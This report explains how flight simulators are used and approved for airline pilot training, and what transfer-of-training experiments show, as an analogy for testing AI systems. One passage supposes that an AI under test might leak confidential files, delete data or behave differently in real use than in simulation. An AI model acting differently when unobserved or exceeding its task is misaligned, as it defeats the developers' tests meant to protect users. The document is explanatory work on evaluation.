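# Flight simulators in pilot training and what their record means for testing AI systems

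## How airline pilots are trained and licensed in simulators

A flight simulator is a machine on the ground that reproduces an aircraft's cockpit, handling and surroundings closely enough for a pilot to fly it like the real aircraft. Airlines use simulators to teach pilots a new aircraft, to rehearse failures that nobody would deliberately cause in flight, and to test pilots regularly throughout their careers. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept most of this work in place of flying the aircraft, and a pilot can now qualify on a type of airliner without having flown it.

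When examiners test pilots in a simulator, they infer that a pilot who handles an engine failure there would also handle one in a real aircraft with passengers aboard. Aviation has some ninety years of experience with the question of when good performance in a simulation justifies trust in performance outside it. Developers of AI systems, who test their products in simulated settings before release, now face a version of that question.

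### What a simulator consists of

The core of a modern simulator is a computer model of one aircraft. The model uses aerodynamic data to calculate the forces on the aircraft, and equations of motion to calculate its next position, speed and attitude from those forces. The computer solves these equations 50 or 60 times a second. Each time, it reads the pilot's controls and switches, calculates how the engines and control surfaces respond, and updates everything the pilot sees, hears and feels to match the aircraft's new state.

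The pilot sits in a cockpit with working instruments. In a full flight simulator, the cockpit is a complete replica of one aircraft type's, and actuators make the controls resist with the same force as the real ones. Projectors supply the outside view, usually through a large curved mirror that makes distant objects look distant from both seats. Six legs under the cabin move it. They cannot move far enough to reproduce a long acceleration such as a take-off run, so they give the pilot the start of the push and then ease back. From a station behind the pilots, an instructor can change the weather, simulate an engine failure, or return the aircraft to the start of an approach for another attempt.

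Regulators test and grade the devices they approve for training or checking pilots, which they call flight simulation training devices. The lowest devices on the US scale are fixed cockpits with accurate switches and systems, which are good for learning checklists and don't need an aerodynamic model. The highest are full flight simulators, which range from Level A to Level D. Level A simulators must move in at least three directions, Level C and D simulators must move in all six, and Level D simulators must also reproduce the aircraft's characteristic noises and vibrations. In mid-2018 about 1,270 simulators for commercial airliners were in service, and 85 per cent of them were full flight simulators.

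A simulator that matches the aircraft more closely does not guarantee better training. *The Limits of Realism* (Darby, 2011) reviews a collection of studies on aviation training in which one group of researchers distinguished fidelity, how closely a device matches the aircraft, from what they called validity, how well the skills learned in the device fit the situations a pilot will meet. They thought photorealistic simulation helps crews rehearse defined events with known procedures, including surprise events. They saw no particular advantage in it for ambiguous situations under time pressure, and thought cheaper devices could teach crews to share knowledge and divide the work.

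### From the Link Trainer to Appendix H

Edwin Link, whose family built organs and player pianos in Binghamton, New York, completed his first trainer in 1929. Organ bellows tilted a wooden fuselage as the pilot worked the controls, and a cover over the cockpit forced the pilot to fly by instruments alone. Flying schools showed little interest. In 1934 the US Army Air Corps took over carrying air mail, often in weather its pilots were little prepared for, and twelve of them died in 78 days. Link flew to a meeting with Air Corps officers through fog they had thought unflyable, and the Corps ordered six trainers at $3,500 each. His company built more than 10,000 during the Second World War.

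The early Link Trainer taught one skill and did not replicate any particular aircraft. Simulators replaced training in the aircraft gradually, a history the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recounted in the preamble to its June 1980 rule, *Advanced Simulation* (1980). In 1954 the US authorities first let airlines carry out all but four manoeuvres of a pilot's regular proficiency check in a simulator. Simulators with a view outside the cockpit went on sale in the late 1960s, and computer-generated views followed. By the end of 1973 a candidate for the airline transport pilot certificate, the licence that US airline pilots hold, needed only about an hour and a half of training in the aircraft, to get the feel of it and to learn landing, which simulators could not yet teach. From 1978 pilots who were already qualified could keep up their required landings in a simulator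 approved for the purpose.

The 1980 rule added Appendix H to Part 121, the US regulations for airlines. The appendix set out three phases, each requiring a better simulator and allowing more training to move out of the aircraft. Phase I covered the landings just mentioned. Phase II let airlines train and check pilots entirely in the simulator if the pilots were moving between similar aircraft or from copilot to captain. Phase III extended this to newcomers, except for work on a parked aircraft, supervised flying in airline service, and a check during an ordinary flight. The FAA noted in a later rule that no "advanced simulators" existed when it adopted these standards.

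The FAA's reasons were safety, cost and the content of training. US airlines had suffered 67 training accidents since 1962, six of them fatal, and a simulator session cannot end in a real crash. The agency also estimated that full adoption would save over 73 million gallons of fuel a year, worth more than $67 million, and another $25 million in operating costs. From accident statistics, it concluded that crews usually crashed because they failed to deal with an abnormal situation, often in bad weather, and seldom because they could not fly a particular manoeuvre. Airlines could not teach crews to handle such situations in an aircraft without endangering it, but a good simulator could reproduce a nearby thunderstorm or an icy runway.

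The argument that simulators would save lives and fuel in training was the stronger one, because it followed almost directly from replacing training flights with simulator sessions. The promise of fewer accidents in passenger service was a forecast, and the FAA cited no comparison of accident rates to support it when setting out the rule's benefits. Airlines adopted the plan anyway. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006) reported that most major carriers did most or all of their training and checking in simulators.

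### One pilot's route into service

Under US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, a pilot who joins a US airline as first officer (copilot) on a jet needs an airline transport pilot certificate and a type rating, which is a qualification to fly one type of aircraft. The airline begins with ground instruction, which lasts 120 hours in the standard programme. The pilot then usually practises procedures in a fixed device before moving to the full flight simulator.

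Much of the simulator course consists of scripted manoeuvres. The instructor announces an exercise, such as an engine failure during take-off, and the pilot flies it, hears what went wrong and flies it again. Airlines must teach some of these exercises in a simulator rather than the aircraft. The eCFR's *Training Program* subpart requires this for escape from windshear, a sudden change of wind that is most dangerous near the ground, and for "extended envelope training". This training includes recovery from upsets, when the aircraft has reached an abnormal attitude or speed, and from a full aerodynamic stall, when the wing loses lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle. Airlines must use a Level C or D simulator for extended envelope training unless the FAA grants an exception.

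The pilot then takes the flying test for the type rating, all of which can be done in a Level C or D simulator. The current Appendix H still excludes three things from the simulator: the inspection of a real aircraft inside and out, supervised flying in service, and the line check, in which an examiner observes a captain on a normal airline flight. These exclusions are close to those of 1980.

Before moving to the aircraft, the pilot flies at least four hours of line-oriented flight training, in which a complete crew flies whole trips in the simulator instead of scripted manoeuvres. One flight must be entirely normal, from leaving the gate at one airport to arriving at another, and a second must contain abnormal and emergency events. The crew has to notice a problem, work out what it is and share the tasks while still flying the aeroplane and talking to air traffic control.

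A newly hired pilot next watches at least two airline flights from the observer's seat. The pilot then spends 25 hours at the controls in airline service, supervised by a check pilot, who is in effect a training captain. Those hours must include at least four flights, and the new pilot must fly at least two of them. All earlier training may have been in simulators, so the pilot's first landing in the real aircraft can be with passengers on board. The pilot must reach 100 hours on the type within 120 days of the test. Until then, a captain who is not a check pilot must handle the take-offs and landings in poor visibility, on a slippery runway or in a crosswind above 15 knots.

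The regulator therefore does not treat the simulator result as final, and requires a period of supervised flying in the real aircraft afterwards. But 25 hours of ordinary flights will very rarely include an engine failure, and no check pilot would cause one with passengers aboard. Supervised flying can confirm that a pilot handles routine work as well as the simulator result suggested, but for emergencies the regulator has to rely almost entirely on the simulator. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which applies a national version of the European rules, makes a similar division in its guidance, *GM1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*. Under that guidance, line checks cover a crew member's work in normal conditions, and the other checks mainly serve to prepare for abnormal and emergency procedures.

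### Checks for the rest of a career

A qualified pilot goes back to the simulator again and again. The eCFR and its training rules set these intervals for US airline pilots under the standard programme:

| Requirement | Captain | First officer | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency check | Every 12 months, plus a further check or a simulator course within the last 6 | Every 24 months a check or line-oriented training; every 12 months a check or any approved simulator course | Simulator or aircraft |
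| Line check | Every 12 months | None | Aircraft on an airline route |
| Three take-offs and landings | Every 90 days | Every 90 days | Aircraft, or simulator of Level B or above |
| Stall and upset training | Every 24 months | Every 24 months | Simulator of Level C or D |

In a proficiency check, the pilot performs prescribed manoeuvres for an examiner. The examiner may stop to give extra training and have the pilot repeat a manoeuvre, but a pilot who still falls short cannot fly for the airline until he or she passes. A passed check can replace ordinary recurrent flight training, but not the stall and upset exercises, which every pilot must practise.

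European practice is similar. Under the UK CAA's *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, the airline's own examination, called an operator proficiency check, is normally valid for six months. A licence proficiency check renews the type rating. The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking* adds that the training programme should cover all major system failures every three years, so a pilot may go a long time without practising a particular failure.

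A prescribed list of tasks is a weak test because pilots know the date of the check and roughly what it will contain, so they can prepare. US regulations offer airlines an alternative. Under the eCFR's *Advanced Qualification Program* subpart, a recurrent session includes a "First Look", in which pilots perform selected tasks before any briefing or practice on them, to measure how far their skills have faded since the last session. The main evaluation is a simulated airline flight that tests flying and teamwork together. With FAA approval, an airline may also replace scheduled line checks with unannounced ones. Each captain must then receive at least one every 24 months, and the airline must carry out at least half as many each year as it has captains.

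Europe uses a different approach, evidence-based training, which originated in a 2013 manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. According to the European Commission (2020), the manual combined technical skill and matters such as attitude in one framework of competencies and described the behaviour an assessor should look for. The European programme has nine competencies, according to a presentation to regulators by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2021). Instructors grade pilots on each one from 1 to 5, after training meant to ensure that they all give the same performance the same grade.

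The UK CAA's *GM1 ORO.FC.230(a);(b);(f) Recurrent training and checking* divides a training module into three phases: evaluation, manoeuvres training and scenario-based training. The first phase assesses the crew's competencies, and most of the remaining simulator time goes to learning. EASA (2019) said the concept was designed to "maximise learning and minimise checking". From 2015 airlines could adopt a mixed form that kept the two traditional proficiency checks. The later, full form replaces both, as EASA explained when it issued the detailed guidance.

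The "evidence" in evidence-based training comes from a data report that EASA requires, a large study of airline operations that identifies where pilots' training needs improvement and ranks the topics. The report is evidence about what pilots should practise, not about whether practising it in a simulator makes them better in the aircraft. Only an experiment or a comparison of outcomes could answer that question.

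### Practice, examination and the testing of designs

So far this report has described simulators in two roles, and manufacturers use them in a third. It helps to distinguish these roles because a simulator can do well in one and badly in another.

The relevant measure of a simulator used for practice is transfer of training, the effect of that practice on performance in flight. A crude simulator can train pilots well, as the Link Trainer's record with instrument flying suggests, and an impressive one can teach a harmful habit. Buyers do not always consider transfer. Darby quotes specialists who complained that many evaluations measure the simulator but never the trainee, so people who approve of the simulation assume the training is good too.

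An examination measures what a particular pilot can do today, so the pilot must behave in the simulator much as he or she would in flight, and be no more alert or better prepared. A pilot who studied the list of manoeuvres the night before might handle a failure perfectly in the simulator, but react slowly to the same failure at the end of a long working day. The session may have been excellent practice, but its result would overstate how well the pilot would perform in flight. The result also applies to only one person on one type of aircraft, and expires within months.

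Manufacturers test designs in engineering simulators, which can represent an aircraft before the first one has flown. Designers use them to find faults in the controls, displays or flight software while changes are still cheap. The pilots in these tests represent all future pilots of the type. The designers want to know whether people of ordinary ability will recognise a failure and respond in time. If the simulated failure is milder or clearer than the real one, or the test pilots are more capable than the average crew, the designers may overestimate how well crews will respond, and that error will affect every aircraft built to the design.

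Developers test an AI system in a simulated environment by giving it invented or replayed users, tools, files and services, so that it can act without affecting real ones. They might give it a fictitious company's mailbox and a week's worth of office tasks, then check the record to see whether it did the work, and whether it sent confidential files to a stranger or deleted something it should have kept. They want to predict how the system will behave in deployment, when real users give it real tasks. The test most resembles a pilot's examination, because developers are judging the system's own behavior, and the result is misleading if the system behaves differently in a real setting. But the result applies more widely than one pilot's pass, and in this respect the test is closer to that of an aircraft design, because developers may release the tested model to millions of people, all of whom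 an error in the verdict would affect.

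## How a simulator is tested against the aircraft and approved

A session in a simulator counts towards a US pilot's training or checking only if the FAA has approved that individual machine. The rules are in Part 60 of the federal aviation regulations, and its Appendix A covers full flight simulators for aeroplanes. Every machine has one sponsor, such as an airline or a training centre, which is responsible to the FAA for the machine's condition even if another company maintains it.

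The sponsor has to show that the simulator responds as the aircraft did in flight tests, within permitted differences. Pilots who know the aircraft then fly the simulator and judge whether it represents the aircraft.

### Measurements from the aircraft

In the flight tests, a crew flies set manoeuvres in an aircraft fitted with recording equipment. For each manoeuvre the FAA wants a record of the pilot's control inputs, the weather, the aircraft's weight and balance, and its condition at the start, so that engineers can recreate the situation in the simulator. These records make up most of the data package. They usually come from the manufacturer, but another company may equip an aircraft and collect its own data. The FAA has refused some packages from inexperienced suppliers, who sent irrelevant or badly labelled data or left out the starting conditions.

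Some of the reference data are calculated. For stopping distance on an icy runway, for example, the FAA accepts a figure based on dry-runway tests and the known effect of ice on braking. It also accepts results from a manufacturer's engineering simulator after a small change to the aircraft, provided that flight tests validated the original model. The permitted difference is then generally 40 per cent of the usual one, because the training simulator runs the same model that produced the reference data and should match them almost exactly. This stricter test shows whether the sponsor has installed the model correctly, but it cannot reveal an error in the model itself because both simulators would have it.

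Airlines also need simulators for a new aircraft type before its flight tests are complete. The FAA can give these simulators interim approval based on predicted data and limited flight tests. Interim approval normally lasts at most two years, and the sponsor must apply for full approval within a year of the manufacturer's final data release.

### The qualification test guide

The sponsor sets out its evidence in the qualification test guide. For every objective test, meaning one with a measured result, the guide gives the starting conditions, the procedure, the aircraft's data, the simulator's result, and the largest difference the FAA permits between the two, called the tolerance. Some tests cover take-off, climb, cruise, stopping, engine response, control forces, and how the aircraft pitches, rolls and yaws. Others measure the simulator's motion, outside view and sound. Level C and D simulators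 must be able to run the tests automatically, but a person must also be able to fly each one by hand.

Many of the tests compare the simulator with the aircraft over a whole stretch of flight. In the FAA's test of a normal take-off, the record runs from the release of the brakes to a height of at least 200 feet. The simulator has to stay within 3 knots of the aircraft's speed, 1.5 degrees of its pitch angle and 20 feet of its height.

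The test of a normal climb is simpler. The aircraft climbs with all engines running and its flaps and landing gear retracted, and the simulator repeats the climb over at least 1,000 feet. The simulator's airspeed must be within 3 knots of the aircraft's, and its rate of climb within 100 feet per minute or 5 per cent. Where the tables give two tolerances, the sponsor may generally use the more generous one.

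Suppose that the real aircraft climbed at 280 knots and gained 2,400 feet per minute. Five per cent of 2,400 is 120, which is more than 100, so the simulator may differ by up to 120 feet per minute. Two invented simulators might then give these results:

| | Aircraft | Permitted range | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (knots) | 280 | 277 to 283 | 282 | 281 |
| Rate of climb (feet per minute) | 2,400 | 2,280 to 2,520 | 2,310 | 2,240 |
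| Result | | | Pass | Fail |

Simulator 2 matches the speed more closely but climbs 160 feet per minute too slowly, perhaps because its model has too little thrust or too much drag. For an aircraft that climbed at only 1,500 feet per minute, 5 per cent would be 75 feet per minute, so the larger limit of 100 would apply instead.

If a simulator fails a test, the FAA's team may repeat it or let the sponsor amend the guide. A simulator that misses the standard for one level may still qualify at a lower one. For instance, one that fails the sound tests for Level D could be approved at Level C. The FAA also tells its evaluators to use engineering judgement, and to fail a result when it is clearly outside the tolerance.

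Tests can cover only some of the conditions in which an aircraft flies, so an engineer could in principle adjust a simulator's model until it passed them and leave it wrong everywhere else. The FAA forbids models that are correct only at the test points. But the test results alone could not reveal such a model, which is one reason to have pilots fly the simulator as well.

### What the pilots judge

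Before the FAA's visit, pilots chosen by the sponsor and qualified on the aircraft fly every task listed for the qualification level the sponsor is seeking. They must confirm that the simulator performs and handles like the aircraft within the normal operating range. They or other trained staff also check that the cockpit matches the aircraft's and that the simulated systems work as they should. An FAA pilot then assesses the simulator separately. These subjective tests can reveal faults that no single measurement would show, such as a landing that feels wrong although each recorded quantity is within its tolerance. But they have no numerical standard and rely on the pilots' memory of the aircraft.

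A sponsor that completed the tests at the simulator manufacturer's factory must repeat at least a third of them at the training site. The FAA then issues a Statement of Qualification, which gives the simulator's level and lists the tasks it is approved for. The list may leave out tasks that nobody has evaluated, such as windshear training. The completed guide becomes the master copy for all later tests. The sponsor still needs permission to use the simulator in its training programme from the FAA officials who oversee that programme.

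### Inspections, defects and loss of approval

Simulators wear out and engineers change their software, so the sponsor must check the simulator within the 24 hours before any use and inspect it at least four times a year, completing all the required objective tests annually. When the sponsor learns of new data on how the aircraft handles, it must tell the FAA within ten days. Within 45 days of learning of the data, it must also say when it will update the simulator or why it will not.

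The FAA normally returns every 12 months, but it can extend this to up to 36 months if the sponsor's quality system justifies it. A visit takes about four hours. Evaluators repeat about 8 to 15 objective tests in the first third of that time and spend the rest flying a sample of tasks. They may also arrive unannounced, and if a crew is training, they sit in on the session.

Instructors and examiners must write any defect they find into a log kept with the simulator. Nobody may knowingly use the simulator for a manoeuvre that needs the broken part, and the sponsor generally has 30 days to repair it. The instructor has to decide whether an exercise needs the part. If a cabin-pressure gauge is broken, for example, an instructor might reasonably run engine-failure practice but not practice for a loss of cabin pressure.

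Approval lapses automatically if the sponsor misses a required inspection, moves the simulator to another location, even one nearby, or loses the master guide and does not replace it within 30 days. When the FAA finds that a simulator no longer meets the standard, it must give the sponsor at least seven days to respond. Its decision takes effect no sooner than 30 days after the sponsor receives it, and an appeal suspends the decision, except in an emergency. A simulator that the FAA considers substandard can therefore remain in service for weeks, although it still may not be used with a necessary part broken. Anyone who knowingly uses a device without an approved sponsor and claims training credit for it has the same duties as a sponsor.

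The FAA generally holds an older simulator to the standards under which it was first approved, so two Level D simulators for the same aircraft may have passed different tests. However, the FAA can issue a directive ordering changes to existing simulators for safety reasons.

### The validated envelope and the weakness beyond stall warning

The validated envelope of a simulator is the range of speeds, attitudes and conditions in which engineers have checked it against data from the aircraft. Engineers often draw it as a chart of two angles. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and sideslip is how far the nose points to the left or right of the direction of travel. Outside the validated envelope, the simulator's computer extends the model to keep calculating forces, and the cockpit looks and sounds as convincing as before, so the pilot cannot tell that the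 response may be wrong.

Older simulators became less accurate soon after the stall warning, the alert that sounds or shakes the control column before the wing stalls. US standards had required stall tests since 1980, and most Level C and D simulators already contained flight data up to the stall. But the tests mainly measured the speed at which the aircraft stalled and covered little of how its handling deteriorated after the warning. A crew might therefore practise stalls without the shaking, sluggish controls or sudden roll that the real aircraft would produce.

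Better data were hard to get. A stalled aircraft is less stable, and slight differences in how it enters the stall or in the condition of its surfaces can change how it then behaves. Test crews also cannot safely test every stall. The manufacturer Embraer told the FAA that testing the most hazardous stalls requires equipment such as a tail parachute, which changes how the aircraft behaves during recovery if the crew uses it.

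### The 2016 amendment

In 2010 Congress required airline pilots to train in recovering from stalls and upsets, and the FAA made airlines provide that training in simulators by March 2019. The agency then had to ensure that the simulators were good enough. It reviewed several accidents and concluded that poor simulators may have contributed to some of them. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016) added tests for full stalls, upsets, icing, gusting crosswinds and bounced landings.

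For full stalls, the aerodynamic model must now extend at least 10 degrees beyond the angle of attack at which the aircraft stalls. CAE, a simulator manufacturer, objected that a pilot who recovers correctly reduces the angle at once and never gets that far past the stall. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, replied that an overshoot of about 10 degrees was typical in its case files, and that the angle had reached 13 degrees beyond the stall in the 2009 Colgan Air crash. The FAA kept the requirement because pilots in training make mistakes, and the model should still be valid when they do. It conceded that 10 degrees might not cover a pilot who repeatedly fought the stick pusher, a device that forces the control column forward to lower the nose, but it thought an instructor should have stopped the exercise by then.

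The rule also covers airliners whose computers normally prevent a stall, because those protections have failed in past accidents. Instructors have to switch the protections off to teach stall recovery.

In the FAA's stall test, the simulator's pitch and angle of attack must each be within 2 degrees of the reference data up to the stall. Bank must be too, but only until the stall warning. Between the warning and the stall, the rates of roll and yaw need only show the correct trend and size. Past the stall there are no numerical tolerances. The simulator only has to show the correct trend, and must drop its nose or roll if the real aircraft does. Where flight tests would be too dangerous, the sponsor may take the reference data from a model that engineers have built by analysis, for instance from wind-tunnel measurements and known aerodynamic principles.

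The FAA defended this lower standard by pointing to what the pilot needs to learn. It argued that it matters little whether the aircraft rolls 10 degrees left or 20 degrees right in the stall, because the pilot should respond the same way, by reducing the angle of attack first and dealing with the roll afterwards. A simulator that never rolled would train pilots poorly, since they would not have to resist the temptation to correct the roll first. The agency therefore asks for a model "sufficiently exemplar" of the aircraft for the exercise to succeed. It also cited its own comparison of several stall models in a simulator.

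Dassault, a maker of business jets, warned that extending a model beyond its data could produce behaviour very different from the aircraft's. FlightSafety, a training company, asked who would be liable if a model built on judgement proved inadequate. The FAA said that it had no authority to release anyone from liability, and that engineering judgement already worked in simulators for many conditions between and beyond those tested in flight. That record is less reassuring for stalls than for ordinary flight, because the agency described a stalled aircraft's behaviour as apparently chaotic. The agency's argument from the recovery procedure is more convincing, but holds only if the model includes every kind of aircraft behaviour that might tempt a pilot into the wrong response.

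An expert pilot, who must know the training exercises and have stalled the real aircraft or another version covered by the same type rating, provides the main check on this. Stalls in another simulator do not count, because pilots could then approve one simulator for feeling like another when nobody had compared either with an aircraft. For older aircraft types with few such pilots left, the FAA may accept another method. The expert can also assess the model once in an engineering simulator, if measurements then confirm that the sponsor has installed it faithfully in the training simulator.

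Several airlines wanted permission to reduce the buffet, the heavy shaking that often precedes a stall, to protect their equipment. The FAA allowed limits where the shaking would damage the simulator or endanger the people in it, but refused a general right to reduce it because buffet may be the pilot's only distinct sign of a stall. The FAA's own Boeing 737 simulator had gone through about 700 stalls in five weeks without reported damage, with the buffet at two and a half times its earlier strength.

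Upset exercises take the aircraft beyond 25 degrees nose up, 10 degrees nose down or 45 degrees of bank. Boeing and the trade association Airlines for America said that existing models might well be adequate for these exercises. The FAA agreed that many probably were, but called the claim unsupported because in most cases data suppliers had never told the airlines where the validated envelope ended. The amendment requires sponsors to obtain the envelope's limits and keep their exercises inside them. The instructor's station must show the pilot's control inputs and whether the simulator is still within the envelope and the aircraft's operating limits.

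The changes for bad weather are smaller. Some earlier simulators represented ice mainly as extra weight, which a pilot can hardly notice. The new standard requires simulators to reproduce ice's effect on lift, drag and handling, and on the engines where appropriate, though analysis may again replace flight data. An anonymous commenter worried that dramatic icing effects would train pilots to overlook the subtle signs in a real aircraft, and the FAA agreed that simulators should show only effects typical of the aircraft type. Crosswind gusts must be strong enough that the aircraft would leave the runway if the pilot did nothing. The simulator must also reproduce the effects of touching down at an abnormal attitude, for training in bounced landings.

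The FAA estimated that adapting existing simulators for the new training would cost $72.7 million. It left approval for full stalls optional, so that sponsors who did not teach them would not have to pay for new models. Even a Level D simulator may therefore lack that approval. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, wanted the FAA to approve only simulators that could perform all the new exercises, and warned that a mixed fleet would need close oversight. The FAA relies on each simulator's list of approved tasks to prevent mistakes, so an airline has to check the list as well as the level.

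### International standards and device categories

ICAO publishes a manual of simulator standards, Document 9625, and many countries base their rules on it. When countries share standards, manufacturers don't have to build a different version of a simulator for each country, and sponsors don't have to prepare separate documents for each. The FAA had already adopted some standards from ICAO and from the Joint Aviation Authorities, the European body that preceded EASA, when it created Part 60 in 2006.

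ICAO's newer categories link a device's fidelity more closely to the tasks pilots will practise in it. Type VII corresponds to the FAA's highest full flight simulators, and Type V is a very accurate device without motion. In 2016 the FAA adopted much of the ICAO manual's wording on stalls and added a fixed device modelled on Type V. It kept its own levels but allowed itself to accept other standards if a sponsor shows that fidelity will not suffer.

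In July 2026 the FAA still graded full flight simulators from Level A to Level D. But its separate approvals for stalls and upsets partly resemble ICAO's categories, because they depend on what a particular simulator can reproduce. The FAA may accept another country's evaluation of a simulator located there if the two governments have an agreement covering it.

### Likeness to the aircraft and value for training

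None of these tests measures whether a pilot flies better after using the simulator. A computer runs many of the objective tests with no trainee on board. The pilots in the subjective tests can already fly the aircraft, so they can judge whether the simulator resembles it but have no direct evidence of what a newcomer would learn. The 2016 amendment comes closer, because the FAA based the required fidelity for stalls on the purpose of the exercise, but a sponsor still does not have to show that any pilot recovered better afterwards.

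In its 2006 rule on approving simulators, the FAA wrote that training is most effective when the device closely matches the aircraft, and it allows more training and testing in higher-level devices. The FAA approves a device by establishing that it matches the aircraft, and assumes that the match makes training effective. During the consultation on the rule, a member of the public asked for statistics proving that simulator training had reduced accidents. The FAA offered none in its reply to the general comments, and said that the rule simply set requirements for approving the devices.

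## Experiments on whether simulator practice improves real flying

To learn whether a simulator makes people better pilots, researchers have to train some people with it and others without it, then compare how they fly. They have run such experiments since the 1940s, mostly with military pilots and beginners in light aircraft. The results support simulator training in general. They are much less clear about how realistic the simulator has to be, and they provide little evidence on whether practising an emergency prepares a crew for a real one.

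### Testing pilots in an aircraft or in another simulator

In a true transfer experiment, one group practises in the simulator and a control group does not. Both groups then fly the aircraft, and the researchers measure their errors or count how many hours or attempts each pilot needs to reach a set standard. Researchers usually assign the pilots at random. If they have only a few pilots, they may match the groups by scores from an earlier test.

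An experiment on a single simulator feature, such as motion, needs three groups. *Training Effectiveness of Platform Motion* (Martin, 1981), which summarizes six US Air Force experiments, explains why. If pilots who trained in a moving simulator fly no better than pilots who trained in a fixed one, both groups may have learned a great deal, or neither may have learned anything. Researchers can tell only by comparing them with a third group that had no simulator training.

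A quasi-transfer study tests pilots in a second simulator, or in the same simulator with a different set-up, instead of in an aircraft. This is cheaper, gives every pilot the same weather, and lets researchers simulate an engine failure when it would be most dangerous. But if the test simulator shares a fault with the training simulator, pilots who have learned to cope with that fault will look better trained than they are. Neal, Fussell and Hampton (2020), in *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature*, found 26 aeroplane transfer experiments from 2004 to 2018, only ten of which tested pilots in an aircraft.

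### How much flying time an hour in the simulator saves

Two formulas express the result of a transfer experiment. Y0 is the number of aircraft hours pilots need to reach the standard without a simulator, and Yx is the number they need after X hours in a simulator.

Percent transfer = (Y0 − Yx) / Y0 × 100

Transfer effectiveness ratio = (Y0 − Yx) / X

Suppose students need 50 hours in the aircraft without a simulator, but only 40 after 20 hours in one. Percent transfer is (50 − 40) / 50, or 20 per cent. The transfer effectiveness ratio is (50 − 40) / 20, or 0.5, so each simulator hour replaced half an hour of flying on average. If the students had needed 200 simulator hours to save the same ten hours of flying, the ratio would fall to 0.05, but percent transfer would still be 20 per cent because it doesn't include time spent in the simulator.

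The average also conceals a decline. In this invented example, the same students receive different amounts of simulator training:

| Simulator hours | Aircraft hours still needed | Percent transfer | Transfer effectiveness ratio | Aircraft time saved by each of the last ten simulator hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | – | – | – |
| 10 | 43 | 14% | 0.70 | 0.7 hours |
| 20 | 40 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.3 hours |
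| 30 | 39 | 22% | 0.37 | 0.1 hours |

The first simulator hours save the most flight time because students are learning basic procedures and how to read the instruments. Later they repeat what they already know, and the simulator may not be able to teach what they still lack. The ratio has to fall eventually, because students cannot save more than the original 50 hours however long they spend in the simulator.

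If a simulator hour costs a fifth as much as an aircraft hour, it pays for itself when it saves at least 0.2 hours of flying. In the table, the second ten hours meet that threshold but the third ten don't, so a flying school that looked only at the average ratio of 0.37 would buy ten hours too many. Neither formula includes the value of practising exercises that nobody would attempt in the aircraft, which is a large part of what airlines use simulators for.

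Real experiments show a similar decline. In a 2005 analysis, Rantanen and Talleur found that a conventional simulator without an outside view became less cost-effective after about ten hours, according to *Transfer of Training from Flight Training Devices to Flight for Ab-Initio Pilots* (Macchiarella, Arban and Doherty, 2006). Neal and colleagues summarise a review of military studies by Carretta and Dunlap. In some of those studies, pilots kept improving for about 25 simulated missions and then levelled off.

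### Results from military pilots and beginners

Hays, Jacobs, Prince and Salas reviewed the early experiments for the US Navy in work published between 1990 and 1992. They used meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate experiments. They found 247 works, but only 26 experiments gave enough information to include: 19 on jets and seven on helicopters. In more than 90 per cent of the comparisons for jets, pilots who trained in both a simulator and the aircraft did better than pilots who trained in the aircraft alone. The reviewers could draw no conclusion about helicopters. *Fidelity Requirements for Army Aviation Training Devices* (Stewart, Johnson and Howse, 2008) attributes this mainly to the small number of usable helicopter experiments.

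The jet result is consistent, but the 90 per cent figure shows only how often the simulator group did better, not by how much. The experiments also date from 1957 to 1986, and some tested the pilots in a simulator. When simulator sessions were added to the normal flying, the extra practice alone could explain part of the advantage.

The six Air Force experiments that Martin summarised all finished with flights in a real aircraft. One experiment had three groups of eight students, none of whom had started flying. Two groups practised more than 20 basic tasks, including turns, take-offs and stalls, over ten simulator sessions. Both then flew the T-37 training jet significantly better than the third group, which had no simulator practice. In another experiment, fighter pilots who had practised bombing in a simulator dropped live bombs more accurately than those who had not.

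Simulator practice was much less useful for advanced manoeuvres. Students improved at seven of eight aerobatic tasks in the simulator, but the practice significantly helped with only one, the barrel roll, when they flew the aircraft. Pilots converting to the F-4E fighter also improved at combat manoeuvres in the simulator but showed no significant advantage in the air. Instructors who saw only the simulator sessions would have thought both courses were working.

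Macchiarella and colleagues tested a much heavier use of ground training at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. The registrar randomly assigned 38 beginners to one of two courses for the private pilot certificate. Eighteen did all their training flights in a Cessna 172. The other 20 spent 60 per cent of a 69.7-hour course in a fixed training device with a real Cessna cockpit and a 220-degree outside view, which left about 28 hours in the aircraft. They had to meet the official standard for each task in the device before trying it in the air.

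Instructors counted how many attempts each student needed in the aircraft to master each of 34 tasks. The device saved a significant number of attempts on most tasks. For the preflight inspection, the average fell from 3.6 attempts to 1.4. In an earlier experiment by Stewart, Dohme and Nullmeyer, each simulator attempt saved about half an attempt in the aircraft, with an overall ratio of 0.55 for eight tasks.

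The Embry-Riddle instructors counted the attempts of their own students and must have known which course each student was on, so their expectations could have influenced the counts. The researchers also replaced missing values, nearly a tenth of the data, with the average for the student's group. This makes each group look more uniform than it was and makes the difference between the groups look more certain. Even so, the experiment is unusual in combining random assignment, a modern device and a real aircraft.

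These studies all used simulators for practice, but Taylor and colleagues (2004) used them to examine pilots, in an experiment that Neal and colleagues describe. Seventy-five pilots took an instrument proficiency check, a test of flying without outside references. A third took it on a personal-computer trainer, a third in a fixed training device and a third in a light aircraft. All of them then took a second check in the aircraft. The researchers found no significant differences between the three settings, which supports examining pilots on the ground. But a pilot's result on the first check did not predict the result on the second, possibly in part because a single check is an unreliable measure of a pilot wherever it takes place.

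### Why a closer match does not guarantee better training

Stewart and colleagues reviewed the research for the US Army and found that it did not support the belief that more realism means better training, a belief that also underlies the FAA's grading of simulators. They thought the teaching method mattered more.

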